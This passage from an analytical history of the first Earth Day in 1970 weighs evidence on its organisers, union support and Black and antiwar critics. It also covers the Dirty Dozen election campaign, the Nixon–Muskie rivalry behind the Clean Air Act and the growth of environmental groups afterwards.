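In his view, the speakers learned too, because tens of thousands of them had never spoken in public about the environment and had to work out what they thought.

Many of the organisers were new to the cause, so they had more to learn from the planning than experienced conservationists would have had. Students led most of the events at schools and colleges, while housewives and young doctors, lawyers and planners did much of the work in towns. The national staff, who had come from other movements, are a good example of Rome's point. Hayes was still running an environmental foundation in Seattle fifty years later.

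But the interviews cannot show how many organisers stayed in the movement. People who stayed are easier to find, and more likely to want to talk about 1970, than people who ran one event and left. Some organisers, like the chairmen of ENACT, would probably have gone into environmental work anyway. In *Earth day* (2010), an article in *Environmental History*, Rome himself wrote that historians knew remarkably little about the thousands of local events. A better test would compare organisers with similar students on campuses where nobody organised an Earth Day event.

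The closest Rome comes to a comparison is Earth Day 1990, which Hayes also led. This time he had a budget of $3 million, consultants, focus groups and a logo. The executive director, Christina Desser, wanted a national political campaign without the politicians, which was close to what Dutton had proposed in 1969. More than a million people came to Central Park. Yet Rome thinks the 1990 event had less of a lasting effect than the 1970 one, and Hayes agrees. Rome thinks this was because the organisers asked people to make simple commitments, such as recycling and saving energy, and left them little to work out for themselves. The young people inspired by the 1990 event mostly joined existing organisations.

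This fits the training argument but is weak evidence for it. By 1990 there were environmental agencies, courses and large national groups to join, so a young person had much less reason to start something new. Earth Day was also no longer a new idea, and Rome concedes that a second attempt may have been bound to achieve less, however Hayes organised it.

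## Who joined and who stayed out: unions, Black activists and the antiwar left

In early 1970, students put a car on trial in Ann Arbor and buried another in San Jose. The United Auto Workers (UAW), most of whose 1.5 million members made cars or car parts, helped pay for the national Earth Day campaign. Some of the people who lived with the worst pollution stayed away from Earth Day or came to criticize it.

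### Why the auto workers' union helped

The UAW's $2,000 pledge was among the first the national office received, and the union's later help was worth more. *Earth Day, Labor, and Me* (Common Dreams, 2010), an essay by a former union official, quotes Denis Hayes as saying that the union printed and mailed all of his office's materials at its own expense, even those that attacked cars, and that its organisers turned out workers in every city where it had members. At the ordinary letter rate of six cents, one mailing to the office's list of 60,000 names would have cost $3,600, though bulk post was cheaper.

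Hayes called the UAW by far the largest contributor and said the first Earth Day would probably have "flopped" without it. The Conservation Foundation had pledged $25,000, so his claim about contributions can be true only if the union's printing, postage and later gifts came to more than that, which is possible. But Nelson had thought the day could succeed without the national office, and most events took place in schools. The UAW probably mattered most to Hayes's office and to industrial cities.

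Others have made larger claims. The Toledo Blade (2022) reported that the historian Douglas Brinkley told a conference of environmental journalists that Walter Reuther, the union's president, was "the No. 1 environmentalist in America". The UAW maintains that Earth Day would not exist without him, but its account is not a careful history. It credits Hayes with coining the name, which came from Julian Koenig.

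Reuther's reasons began with his members' lives outside the factory. He asked what good a dollar an hour more was "if your neighborhood is burning down", and what good another week's vacation was if the children couldn't swim in the lake. Pollution was making the wages and vacations the union had won worth less. Olga Madar, the first head of the union's conservation department, pointed out that members "breathe the same air and drink and bathe in the same water" as their neighbours. At the union's 1970 convention in Atlantic City, Reuther told delegates that the environment was where they lived, not just faraway scenery for vacationers.

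The official who wrote the Common Dreams essay grew up in a union family in Cleveland, where smoke from the steel mills meant people had work. On a weekend his family would catch fifty to a hundred perch from Lake Erie and eat them, until signs went up telling people not to. Families like his knew from experience what Galbraith had argued, that private wages could not buy a clean lake.

None of this answers the question Ted Doan of Dow asked Reuther in Ann Arbor, whether car workers would stop making polluting cars. The union wanted the companies to make cleaner ones. Cleaner cars would still need workers to build them, and a federal standard would bind every manufacturer, so no company could win sales by ignoring it. Hayes recalled that Reuther endorsed the clean-air bill the big carmakers were trying to kill or weaken. According to KQED's *When Rivers Caught Fire* (2024), Edward Cole, the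 president of General Motors, soon promised "pollution-free" cars by 1980. He did not deliver them. But while the head of the largest carmaker was saying such cars were possible, the union could support strict rules without telling its members their jobs were at risk.

Reuther also said in 1970 that unions should raise pollution at the bargaining table. He died in a plane crash on 9 May, less than three weeks after Earth Day. The UAW was willing to lobby about pollution, but when about 400,000 of its members struck General Motors that autumn, they wanted higher wages, protection against inflation and earlier retirement.

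Support was harder to maintain when jobs were scarce. Car sales fell after the oil crisis of 1973, and the UAW came to favour giving the companies more time to meet emission standards. *Spirit of Black Lake* (2018) examines the union's 1976 conference on jobs and the environment. By then, carmakers were blaming environmental rules for layoffs. Building workers had a more direct conflict, because they lost their work if a power station was cancelled, while car workers could hope to build a different car. In the 1970s the Common Dreams essayist belonged to a labourers' local that was helping to build the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania while environmentalists protested against it. The local's bumper sticker read, "Hungry and Out of Work? Eat an environmentalist!" He objected to the sticker because the protesters were asking whether a plant beside an airport could survive the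 impact of an airliner.

### Steelworkers and farm workers

Other unions took up pollution before the UAW did. Scott Dewey's *Working for the Environment* (1998), a history of organised labour's part in environmentalism before 1970, starts with the deadly smog at Donora in 1948. The United Steelworkers, which represented men in the town's mills, put up $10,000 for an investigation. Unions later lobbied for federal laws on water and air while many politicians still regarded pollution as a local matter. In 1969 the Steelworkers held a national conference on air pollution, which mattered to their members because they breathed the fumes both at work and at home.

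Concern for jobs also gave the steelworkers reason to prefer federal law. A company facing a strict local ordinance could threaten to move production to a town without one, leaving its workers to choose between their health and their wages. A national rule weakened that threat, but a company might still close an old plant that was too expensive to clean up.

Dewey's history shows that unions supported environmental causes before students and suburban families made environmentalism popular, so the movement had allied organisations in labour. It is weaker evidence of how ordinary steelworkers felt, because it mainly covers what unions did, and a union could send a lobbyist to Washington without most of its members knowing.

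Farm workers had the most direct grievance, because growers sprayed the fields they worked in. The union led by César Chávez had been on strike against California grape growers since 1965 and was asking shoppers across the country to boycott grapes. By 1969, one of its central demands was that growers stop using DDT and other dangerous chemicals. It also warned shoppers that the grapes might carry pesticide residues, which gave them a reason to support the strike for their own health.

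In July 1970 the main growers signed contracts that banned DDT and several other pesticides from their vineyards. The federal government did not ban most uses of DDT until 1972. Like the Black Action Movement in Ann Arbor, the farm workers asked for something specific from people who could grant it, and the boycott made refusing expensive. Spears counts their campaign among the struggles that historians have often failed to recognise as environmental. At the time most people saw it as a labour dispute, and it would have gone ahead without Earth Day.

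The industrial unions' gains from Earth Day are harder to identify. They had better relations with a popular movement and new allies in Congress. In December 1970 they won a federal law on workplace safety, but they had campaigned for one for years, and a mine explosion that killed 78 men in 1968 had already drawn attention to dangerous work. Environmental concern may have helped the law pass, but it was probably not the main reason.

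### Race, poverty and the fear of a new cause

Whitney Young, who led the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, thought the country should win its war on poverty before starting one on pollution. He objected to "inventing new causes" that let people ignore more dangerous problems. Richard Hatcher, the Black mayor of Gary, Indiana, was harsher. In August 1970, *Time* quoted him as saying that concern with the environment had done "what George Wallace was unable to do". Wallace was the country's best-known segregationist politician. Hatcher meant that concern with the environment had distracted the nation from the problems of Black and brown Americans.

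Both men objected that politicians and the public have limited attention and the government has limited money, and that comfortable people would choose the problem that also affected them. Neither claimed that the air was clean. Gary, a steel town, had some of the worst air in the country. Hatcher was not ignoring the environmentalists either, since Fulton (1970) mentions him along with Ralph Nader and Murray Bookchin in *Will Action Follow ENACT*, an Ann Arbor News article on the Michigan teach-in.

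They had some grounds for this fear. In January 1970 Nixon's adviser Daniel Patrick Moynihan wrote in a memo that the issue of race might benefit from a period of "benign neglect". Newspapers published the memo on 1 March, seven weeks before Earth Day. Nixon had also called the restoration of nature "a cause beyond party and beyond factions" that January, and nobody was describing school integration in those terms. The historian David Stradling notes that Earth Day was much easier for a wide public to accept than antiwar or civil rights activism, and Hatcher probably saw that as part of the problem.

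The argument is weaker about money than about attention. In February Nixon asked for about $1 billion a year to help build sewage plants. The Vietnam War was costing more than $20 billion a year, so it took far more money that could have been spent on the poor. Money saved on sewage plants also might not have gone to housing or schools. Competition for attention is more plausible, but Hatcher and Young offered no way to measure it, and support for the war on poverty began falling before most politicians were talking about pollution.

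Black students at San Jose State College raised the same objection about a specific sum, $2,500. In February 1970, a class taught by John Sperling held a week-long Survival Faire. Bay Nature describes a room filled with smoke to simulate smog and a "population room" packed with naked dolls. The week was to end with the burial of a brand-new car, to symbolize the need for smog-free transport.

Spartan Daily's *Survival Car Jubilantly delivered* (1970) describes how students bought a yellow Ford Maverick with donations and by selling $1 shares in it, including one to the dealer's salesman. Fraternity members pushed the car out of the lot behind two horses and a student dressed as "Ecoman". They never started the engine. When they reached San Jose, the highway patrol pulled them over for blocking traffic, and they had to have it towed most of the way to campus.

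The Black Student Union argued that the money for the car should help poor people and people of colour instead. The car cost about two-fifths of a typical Black family's annual income. According to Myers-Lipton (2021), in *Gaylord Nelson's Earth Day and the Burying of a New Ford Maverick*, a professor was so moved that he promised to raise $2,500 in a week for the college's Equal Opportunity Program. San José State University's guide to the event's archive, *San Jose State College Survival Faire Collection*, gives a different objection, that the money could have gone to environmental groups or lobbying, and doesn't mention Black students. There were probably two sets of opponents, who both objected to burying the car but wanted the money spent on different things.

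Opponents circulated a petition, picketed around the car and threatened to block the parade. On 20 February about 5,000 people gathered for the car's burial. After some argument the crowd voted to go ahead, though people who had come to see the burial were likely to support it.

The Black students had a stronger case than Young in one respect, because they were objecting to a symbolic act that would clean nobody's air, while he was asking the government to put off dealing with a real harm. The organisers could reply that people had bought shares to see a car buried and might not have given money to anything else. But the professor's promise suggests that the protest could raise money too.

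In October a spokesperson for the Survival Faire acknowledged that it had offered no practical solution to exhaust fumes. The students dug up the Maverick to promote a county ballot measure that would pay for rapid transit. They planned to crush the car into a block and make it the cornerstone of the first station. Voters rejected the measure, and the block went to a transportation yard. Promoting rapid transit was a better use of the car than burying it, and people who could not afford to drive would have benefited most from trains. The archive's account gives no sign that the organisers had the Black Student Union's objection in mind.

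Some of the distrust was directed at the universities themselves. Under urban renewal, cities used federal money to clear neighbourhoods they considered run-down, and universities sometimes wanted the land. The University of Pennsylvania's *Troubled Relations* recounts how Black residents accused the university and Philadelphia's redevelopment authority of conspiring to destroy their community. The people who planned Philadelphia's Earth Week had studied at the university. A resident about to lose her home to it might not have wanted to hear its graduates talk about the quality of her surroundings.

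White radicals sometimes made this connection more crudely. At one ecology teach-in, a group dumped bags of garbage on the stage. In *Trashin' Wayne*, an article in the Detroit underground paper *Fifth Estate*, they explained that they wanted the audience to consider "urban renewal in the same light as ecology". They thought the class that ran urban renewal also caused most of the pollution, and that it blamed people's backyard incinerators and barbecues for what came out of its own smokestacks. The garbage probably persuaded few people, but the complaint about blame was fair against a campaign whose own advertisement had named man in general as the carrier of the disease.

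### "Black Survival" in St. Louis

Other Black activists thought pollution was already their issue. The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, a civil rights organisation, and the Black Panthers had been calling for cities to get rid of rats and for "community control" of urban neighbourhoods. Spears notes that mainstream environmental groups had neither demand on their agenda. Carl Stokes, the mayor of Cleveland and the first Black American elected to lead a large city, spoke of "a crisis in the urban environment" and linked measures against pollution with racial progress. He and Hatcher, who had both been elected in 1967 to lead industrial cities in the Midwest, disagreed about whether the new interest in pollution was a threat or an opportunity.

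On the first Earth Day, the Metropolitan Committee for Black Survival staged a play in St. Louis called *Black Survival*. *Our Commitment to Black Survival and Environmental Justice*, a campaign group's message from around the fiftieth anniversary, describes it as a series of vignettes about how lead paint and air pollution harmed Black families' health. The play also dealt with rats. Freddie Mae Brown and the committee wrote the skits, and the national Earth Day staff printed them in a book of speeches and other material from the day.

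Builders had used lead paint in houses for decades, and in old buildings it flaked off walls and window sills. Toddlers ate the flakes, which taste sweet. Enough lead in the blood damages the brain and can kill. White families had been leaving for new suburbs, while discrimination kept many Black families in the older houses. Landlords there had little reason to scrape and repaint, and parents who kept the floors clean still could not fix crumbling walls they did not own.

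Families in the same city had sent in baby teeth for Barry Commoner and his colleagues to test for fallout. Fallout had reached everybody's milk, whereas lead poisoned children in particular homes, and a doctor could detect it with a blood test. Wilbur Thomas, a Black biologist who worked with Commoner, helped local activists with the science and wrote about "Black survival in our polluted cities". Scientists who had worked with parents on fallout could therefore work with a different group of parents on lead.

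The play also framed the problem differently from ENACT's mock trial of the car, where the main victim was the American public as a whole. In *Black Survival*, the victims were Black families in the inner city, and discrimination was a large part of the cause. That pointed to different remedies, such as inspectors, repairs and rat control. White suburban families might have seen little benefit to themselves in these. But the play addressed the concerns of Hatcher and Young in a way that a speech about rivers could not, because getting lead out of a child's bedroom was a way of fighting poverty as well as pollution.

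It is hard to tell how much the play achieved. St. Louis passed an ordinance against lead paint in 1970, but other people had already been working for one. Ivory Perry, a veteran civil rights activist, had come across sick children while helping tenants and had campaigned to have them tested. The ordinance owed more to that campaign than to Earth Day, which gave Brown's committee an occasion to perform and, through the book, some readers outside St. Louis. Robert Gioielli's *Environmental Activism and the Urban Crisis* (2014) covers the St. Louis lead campaign in detail.

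Nelson's speech in Denver answered the critics by widening the definition of the environment to include "rats in the ghetto" and housing "not worthy of the name". He and the St. Louis committee agreed on this point. Hayes's staff included civil rights veterans, who must already have known about slums. But the wider definition did not commit any money, and Nelson had no power to move money from the war to the cities.

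Because the national office refused to set demands, Brown's committee could put on the event it wanted and include lead paint without a white organiser's approval. But this also meant that nobody at the national office had to promise to give rats or lead priority over rivers when Congress returned to work.

### The antiwar left

I. F. Stone, an independent journalist who had opposed the Vietnam War from early on, spoke at the Washington rally on 22 April and called the event a "snow job". He said that the Caesars had used bread and circuses, and that American leaders were learning to use rock music, idealism and harmless social issues to keep the young away from questions that might threaten people in power.

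Many in the New Left, the student radicals of the 1960s, agreed with him. Rome traces their lack of interest to the Port Huron Statement of 1962, the founding manifesto of Students for a Democratic Society, which discussed nature only in a warning about using up resources as the world's population grew. Even in 1970 many radicals dismissed environmentalism as a diversion from social justice.

A minority on the left saw pollution as part of their case against capitalism. Richard Flacks, a member of Students for a Democratic Society, argued in 1966 that the land, air and water would keep getting worse as long as business interests ruled. In 1969 a Berkeley activist started "Earth Read-Out", a radical report on the environment that soon appeared in more than fifty underground newspapers. That spring, students and residents in Berkeley planted trees and flowers on a vacant lot belonging to the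 University of California and called it People's Park. The authorities cleared it by force, and a young man died. The clash led some radicals to see disputes over green space as similar to their other disputes with the state.

The war also linked the antiwar and environmental movements. By the late 1960s reporters were describing how American forces had sprayed defoliants over one-eighth of South Vietnam, and critics called the destruction "ecocide". Companies that sold chemicals to the military also sold them to farmers at home. At the University of California, Los Angeles, antiwar activists who had taken up ecology held a sit-in against recruiters from car and pesticide makers, as other students had done against Dow over the war. Rome finds that the strongest student environmental groups formed on campuses where antiwar activism was strongest.

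Hippies had fewer doubts than the theorists. By one estimate, half a million Americans spent some time on rural communes in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and many more read about them. In Eugene, Oregon, a group called Cyclists Revolting Against Pollution, or CRAP, rode bicycles to show that people could get around without cars. Hippies wanted people to live differently and mostly did not wait for laws to require it, so they were easy to recruit for an Earth Day that made no demands. However, their presence may have put off some of the people Nelson hoped to reach.

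The historian Stephen Fox, whom Rome cites as a dissenter, thought the antiwar and environmental movements had "practically nothing in common". He may have been right about their aims. The evidence of overlap mostly concerns people and methods, such as the teach-in and the sit-in. A student could learn to run a meeting in one movement and use that skill in the other without believing the causes were connected.

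Events soon tested Stone's claim. On 30 April, eight days after Earth Day, Nixon announced that American troops had entered Cambodia. On 4 May, National Guardsmen shot dead four students at Kent State University in Ohio, and students went on strike at hundreds of colleges, including many that had just held teach-ins on pollution. If anyone in power had hoped that Earth Day would keep the campuses quiet about the war, they were disappointed within two weeks. Stone could have said that he meant a slower effect, and the campuses did become quieter after 1970. But by then the government was bringing troops home and drafting fewer men, which is a simpler explanation than Earth Day.

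### Suspicion on the right

Some conservatives thought radicals were running Earth Day. The John Birch Society warned that it fell on Lenin's birthday. James Bentley, a Georgia state official running for governor, sent about $1,600 worth of telegrams suggesting that the event might be a Communist plot. A Mississippi delegate to the Daughters of the American Revolution complained that subversives were planning to make American children live in an environment "that is good for them".

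In April 1971 Senator Edmund Muskie revealed that FBI agents had watched Earth Day rallies, and he released the bureau's report on the Washington rally. Officials defended the surveillance by saying that known radicals had attended, such as Rennie Davis, a defendant in the Chicago conspiracy trial. Davis did attend, as did schoolchildren and members of Congress.

The accusation had badly hurt peace groups ten years earlier, but it did little damage in 1970. A Republican congressman was co-chair, and many local organisers were teachers already known in their towns. The national office had also refused to write the sort of platform that a suspicious reader might have called socialist.

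### How far the coalition reached

The coalition crossed party lines easily. In late April the State News (1970), Michigan State University's student paper, reported that William Milliken, Michigan's Republican governor, had come from three other colleges to speak to about 2,200 students. Don Riegle, a Republican congressman whose district included the General Motors town of Flint, spoke at the same session, though the subject was somewhat risky for him. But speaking to students didn't commit politicians to anything, and neither party had yet had to vote on what a clean car would cost.

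Working-class participation is harder to judge. The unions lent the movement their names, money and printing presses, and the UAW brought some members out. Other workers must have taken part simply as parents. But newspapers didn't picture the typical participant as a worker. In Cleveland, a city full of factory workers, the *Cleveland Press* headline was "Hippies and Housewives Unite to Protest What Man is Doing to Earth". A headline is weak evidence of who was in a crowd, and polls are a better guide to what working people thought. Still, there is much better evidence that unions endorsed the movement than that their members were enthusiastic about it.

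The coalition was weakest across racial lines. Reuther was a prominent supporter of civil rights, but union money alone could not bring in Black workers. Since 1968 some of the Black workers in Detroit's car plants had been organising against his union's mostly white leadership as well as against the companies. The Black students in Ann Arbor and San Jose came to the events mainly to object, and the best-known Black critics thought the timing was wrong. Brown's committee and, in his own way, Stokes did use the day to raise their own grievances, but few of the white organisers then made lead paint or rats a priority. People in St. Louis who wanted lead paint scraped from the walls still had to take it up with landlords and city hall.

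## From a one-day event to laws and lasting organisations

On 24 March 1970, four weeks before Earth Day, the Senate approved a water-pollution law by 80 votes to 0, according to Voteview's *91st Congress > Senate > Vote 345*. The law made polluters pay for cleaning up oil spills, which Congress had more reason to demand after the Santa Barbara spill. Nixon had already signed an even more important law, the National Environmental Policy Act, on 1 January. It requires federal agencies to study and publish the environmental effects of a major project before they go ahead with it. The Senate had passed its version in July 1969, two months before Nelson announced his teach-in, so Earth Day cannot explain the act. Senator Henry Jackson, its sponsor, said that one of its main purposes was to restore public confidence in the federal government.

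Earth Day also gets too much credit for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). An advisory council had been studying how to reorganise the government since 1969, though Earth Day may have made Nixon keener on its advice. He sent Congress the plan for the agency in July 1970. The plan moved parts of fifteen existing agencies into a new one, and it took effect without a new law because neither chamber voted to stop it. Greentech Media's *Earth Day’s Unsung Hero* is wrong to say that Nixon proposed the agency after the environmentalists' election victories that autumn, and that the Senate approved it 100 to 0.

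Earth Day could have had more influence on the elections of November 1970 and on the Clean Air Act, which Nixon signed on December 31.

### The Dirty Dozen

Nelson wanted the campaign to continue after the teach-in. The Harvard Crimson's *Ecology Is a Dodge* quotes him calling it "a vital first step" and asking Americans to help candidates who supported environmental programmes. After 22 April, Hayes and several colleagues turned the national office into a lobbying group called Environmental Action. The group blamed twelve members of the House of Representatives, whom it called the "Dirty Dozen", and tried to get them voted out, whereas the Earth Day advertisement had blamed man in general.

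Other environmentalists were getting involved in elections. David Brower left the Sierra Club in 1969 and founded Friends of the Earth, which planned to support and oppose candidates in 1970. American Heritage's *Organizing For 1970* called this a marked departure for a national conservation organisation.

In an account quoted in Legal Planet's *The Dirty Dozen Rides Again?* (2019), Hayes says that Environmental Action's twelve targets all had terrible environmental records, were in close races, and represented districts with an environmental problem local voters cared about. Greentech Media reports him saying that the list left out some of the members most hostile to the cause because their seats were safe. The organisers wanted to show that the environment could decide an election, which they could not do in a district where the incumbent always won easily.

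Seven of the twelve lost, two Democrats and five Republicans. The first to lose was George Fallon of Baltimore, a Democrat who chaired the House Public Works Committee and opposed spending on mass transit. Paul Sarbanes, a little-known state legislator, beat him in the September primary. Hayes recalled that Fallon's defeat convinced politicians of both parties that anyone could lose.

Environmental Action seems to have relied more on volunteers than on money, and a reliable figure for its spending is hard to find. For comparison, the League of Conservation Voters, a separate group founded in 1970 to support candidates, reported almost $70,000 in campaign contributions for 1972. Pete McCloskey, Earth Day's Republican co-chair, credits students with the Dirty Dozen defeats. In HuffPost's *Earth Day 2017* (2017), he describes hundreds of students, many too young to vote, who went to the targeted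 districts on election day to get people to the polls.

Seven of the twelve targeted members lost, far more than would be expected among typical members of Congress. About 400 House members sought re-election in 1970, and 22 lost, in a primary or in November. At that rate, a random group of twelve would usually have lost one seat or none. But Environmental Action had deliberately picked vulnerable members. If each of the twelve had an even chance of losing, seven or more would have lost about 39 percent of the time even without the campaign. With a one-in-four chance each, that figure falls to about 1 percent. How strongly the result suggests that the campaign mattered therefore depends on how close the races were. Hayes called the seats toss-ups, but he also described Fallon's defeat as a shock to Washington, which would be odd if that race had been a toss-up.

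Other factors also worked against the members on the list. Ten of the twelve were Republicans, and the president's party usually loses House seats in a midterm election. Fallon was 68, and Sarbanes campaigned against the Vietnam War and the city's Democratic machine. Some of Fallon's constituents were fighting a plan to run expressways through their neighbourhoods, an environmental grievance they would have had without Earth Day. A fair test of the list's effect would compare the twelve with equally vulnerable members whom Environmental Action did not target.

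Later lists had mixed results. Grunge's *What Did The Dirty Dozen Mean In 1970?*, which is not a strong source, says that four of the twelve listed candidates lost in 1972 and eight of twelve in 1974. The 1974 figure is weaker evidence of the list's influence because that was the year of Watergate, when Republicans lost nearly fifty seats. In 1972 the League of Conservation Voters took part in another primary defeat, that of Wayne Aspinall of Colorado, once a chief supporter of the Echo Park dam. Aspinall was also running in a redrawn district where many voters did not know him.

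For the campaign to work as a warning, other politicians only had to believe that it had caused the defeats, and they may well have. But the warning came too late to explain the laws that participants often connect with it. McCloskey says that when the new Congress met in January 1971, a majority in both parties claimed to be dedicated environmentalists, and that the landmark laws followed. The strictest of them, the Clean Air Act, was already law by then. Senators had drafted most of it by 11 September 1970, a few days before Fallon lost his primary.

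### How Nixon and Muskie outbid each other

Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine had not set out to be an environmentalist. Lyndon Johnson, then the Senate majority leader, put him on the Public Works Committee as punishment for being too independent. In 1963 Muskie became chairman of its new subcommittee on air and water pollution, a post few of his colleagues wanted. By 1970 the press called him "Mr. Clean". He was also the leading Democratic candidate to run against Nixon in 1972, because a car accident in 1969 had badly damaged Edward Kennedy's chances.

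In the Harvard Gazette's *The culture of Earth Day*, Rome said he did not think Nixon was personally committed to fighting pollution, but that Nixon knew his next opponent would probably be a Democrat who was. In August 1970, the broadcaster Bill Downs recalled in *1970. President Nixon on the State of the Environment* that Republicans had feared Democrats would dominate the pollution issue by election time. He judged those fears groundless because Nixon had by then claimed a good part of the issue for himself.

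The rivalry made the clean-air bill stricter in stages. *The Making of the Clean Air Act*, by Daniels, Follett and Davis, draws on White House memos, records of closed Senate meetings and interviews with the staff. The main steps were these:

| Date | Bill | Limits on pollution in the air | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1969 | Muskie's first bill | Regional, as in the 1967 law | Only what was technically feasible |
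| February 1970 | Nixon's proposal | National | Comparable cuts to the final law, but by 1980 |
| June 1970 | House bill | National | No 1975 deadline |
| September 1970 | Senate bill | National, based on health alone | 90 percent cut by 1975 |
| December 1970 | Final law | National, based on health alone | 90 percent cut by 1975, or 1976 for nitrogen oxides |

Muskie and Nixon each pushed the other into something he had resisted. In 1968 Muskie had warned Congress against "the straitjacket of Federal standards". He wanted each region to set its own limits, but gave that up after Nixon proposed national ones. Nixon worried that Muskie would close down American industry and told his staff not to try to "out-clean" him, but he still signed Muskie's deadline for cars into law.

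Muskie was also under attack from the other side. In May 1970, three weeks after Earth Day, Ralph Nader's researchers published the report *Vanishing Air*, in which they blamed him for the weakness of the 1967 Air Quality Act. They also criticised Nixon, and Salon's *Nixon's environmental bandwagon* (2016) quotes their remark that the bandwagon was "the cheapest ride in town". The report embarrassed Muskie because he was about to run for president as Mr. Clean and Nader was the country's best-known consumer advocate. Muskie's staff director, Leon Billings, organised the reply to Nader, and over the summer Muskie insisted on a much tougher bill.

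The timing suggests the report pushed Muskie, but he also had other reasons to change his mind. In September 1969 the car companies had settled a federal lawsuit that accused them of conspiring for more than a decade to hold back pollution controls. Muskie thought they had lied to him about complying voluntarily. Other senators on the subcommittee were also pressing him. Thomas Eagleton, a Missouri Democrat, argued in July that nothing would happen without a deadline in the law, and Howard Baker, a Republican with an engineering background, was sure the companies could meet one. Billings later said lobbyists had little influence on the drafting, which ten or eleven men did in a closed room.

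Daniels and colleagues cite a theory of why two politicians might both support a stricter law than either wanted, which E. Donald Elliott and his co-authors called the "politicians' dilemma". Suppose that Nixon and Muskie would both have been content with a moderate law. If Nixon proposed one, Muskie could win credit by proposing something tougher, and Nixon could do the same to Muskie. Whoever stopped first would look soft on pollution, so both would keep proposing stricter laws than they preferred.

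A White House memo of 17 September shows the dilemma. John Whitaker, Nixon's environmental adviser, doubted that carmakers could meet the Senate's deadline, but he advised against opposing the bill openly because the administration would be "hurt politically" for being "too soft on pollution". The memo is better evidence for the theory than Nixon's speeches, since Whitaker was not trying to impress voters.

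Competition between the parties could have this effect only if voters cared enough to reward the party that proposed more, and both parties thought they could win those voters. It also helped that carmakers would have to pay first and drivers would not see higher prices until 1975. Earth Day probably contributed by showing politicians how many people cared, but Nixon made his proposal ten weeks earlier, so the competition had already begun. The lawyer Christopher Ahlers argues that the act continued a gradual growth of federal power since 1955. That fits the national limits better than the car deadline, which was a sharp break.

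### What the Clean Air Act required

The act required the federal government to limit the main pollutants in outdoor air to levels that would protect people's health, including, Muskie said, that of the old, the young and the sick. Officials could not weaken a limit on the grounds that meeting it would be expensive. Each state had to write a plan for meeting the limits, and if it failed, the federal government had to write one for it. Earlier laws had been based on what industry could do with the equipment it had, but the new limits were based on what people could safely breathe, and industry had to find the equipment to meet them.

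Congress itself set the emission limits for cars. From 1975, new models had to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) than the 1970 rules allowed. Manufacturers could ask for one extra year. "I don't suppose anyone knows exactly whether they can make it or not," said Senator John Sherman Cooper, the committee's senior Republican, in an article that the Congressional Record (1970) reprints. He added that companies would not make their best effort without a fixed date, and that they could always come back to Congress.

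On 22 September the Senate passed the bill by 73 votes to 0. Daniels and colleagues give the vote as 86 to 0, but the official roll call is the better source. HuffPost reports that only one member of the House voted against the act, but that vote came in June, on the milder House bill, after members had narrowly rejected a 1975 deadline for cars. The near-unanimous votes show that hardly anyone wanted to go on record against clean air, not that Congress agreed on how strict the law should be.

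The two chambers then had to agree on one text, and the bill met much more resistance in private. The White House worked through friendly House members to weaken it while avoiding public statements. Just before the November election, the House negotiators accepted the 1975 deadline, but when they returned afterwards, none of them clearly remembered agreeing to it. Although seven of the Dirty Dozen had just lost, the House side was more willing to resist than before, apparently because the next election was two years away. In December a staff member warned Muskie that holding out would kill the bill. He replied, "then let the bill die". The eight Senate negotiators backed him and the House gave way. Most of this account comes from Billings, who admired Muskie and had helped write the bill, though the White House memos support the main points.

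Nixon considered a veto because of the car standards, according to Legal Planet's *The Clean Air Act Turns Fifty* (2020), but his aides persuaded him to sign and seek changes later. He did not invite Muskie to the signing ceremony. In April 1971 he told car executives privately that his views on the environment were "extremely pro-business".

In May 1972 William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's first head, refused the carmakers' request for an extra year to meet the 1975 emissions deadline. They appealed, a court told him to reconsider, and in 1973 he gave them the year. Congress later allowed more delays. But most new American cars of the 1975 model year had catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust before it leaves the car. Although the industry missed the original deadline, it changed its cars much faster than it had said it could.

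### Members, lawyers and courses

In March 1970 the Sierra Club reported that it had nearly 100,000 members and welcomed the young people organising teach-ins, whose concern it claimed to have helped "spawn". According to figures the sociologists Robert Mitchell, Angela Mertig and Riley Dunlap later compiled for the national groups, the Sierra Club grew from about 83,000 members in 1969 to 136,000 in 1972 and 181,000 in 1979. The Audubon Society grew from 120,000 in 1969 to 232,000 in 1972 and about 300,000 by 1979.

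Those numbers are large, but growth was slowing. The Sierra Club grew by about 25 percent a year in the late 1960s, about 18 percent a year from 1969 to 1972, and about 4 percent a year for the rest of the 1970s. The boom began before Earth Day, which may have prolonged it a little.

The new organisations were a bigger change. Scientists and a lawyer who had fought DDT spraying on Long Island founded the Environmental Defense Fund in 1967. The Natural Resources Defense Council followed in 1970, when the Ford Foundation encouraged some recent Yale law graduates to join with older New York lawyers who had been fighting a power plant on the Hudson River. The Sierra Club's supporters set up a separate legal defence fund in 1971. The Ford Foundation gave money to all three.

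A foundation grant let lawyers work on a case for years without a paying client or a large membership, but it also left them vulnerable. In October 1970 the tax authorities threatened to stop granting tax exemptions to law firms of this kind, which would have cut the firms off from most foundation money. After an outcry, the authorities backed down within weeks. The Ford Foundation, which was also worried about controversy, asked a committee of former presidents of the American Bar Association to advise on the firms it supported.

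In an essay for Process, Rome includes environmental-studies programmes and newspaper beats in the "eco-infrastructure" that Earth Day helped to build. He told the Harvard Gazette that neither existed in 1970, which is a slight overstatement. The *New York Times* already had an environmental correspondent, and the first environmental law journal had appeared in 1969, though most law schools took about another decade to start teaching the subject. The beats gave newspapers someone to cover hearings even when there was no disaster such as an oil spill.

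Ecology centres like the one in Ann Arbor opened mainly in university towns. Many funded themselves by recycling, which cities did not yet do. They kept some of the local organisers together and gave people who had learned to run an event a place to use that skill. When cities began to collect bottles and newspapers, the centres had achieved one of their aims, but some lost their main income.

### Did professionals replace participants?

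Some of the movement's supporters think it gave up too much by relying on lawyers and lobbyists. Rome writes that the staffs of the big environmental groups are good at assembling evidence, arguing in court and raising money, but seldom ask what kind of surroundings people want or who should decide. In his view, those questions drew people to the first Earth Day. In *Diminished Democracy* (2003), the political scientist Theda Skocpol found a broader shift in American civic life, from federations with local chapters to professional organisations with mailing lists, whose members mainly send money.

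The criticism fits the new legal groups well. A supporter of the Natural Resources Defense Council in the 1970s could pay dues and read a newsletter, but had no local chapter to attend and no vote for the board. Counting such people as members makes the base look more active than it was, because many were sympathisers who did little more than write a cheque. They could also leave as easily as they had joined, by not answering the next letter.

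This description fits the Sierra Club less well, because its members still elected the board, ran local chapters and went on outings. Participation in the older clubs had also been limited, since some of them had vetted newcomers over dinner. But the mailing lists did not replace the thousands of local committees that had organised Earth Day, most of which had no reason to exist after 22 April.

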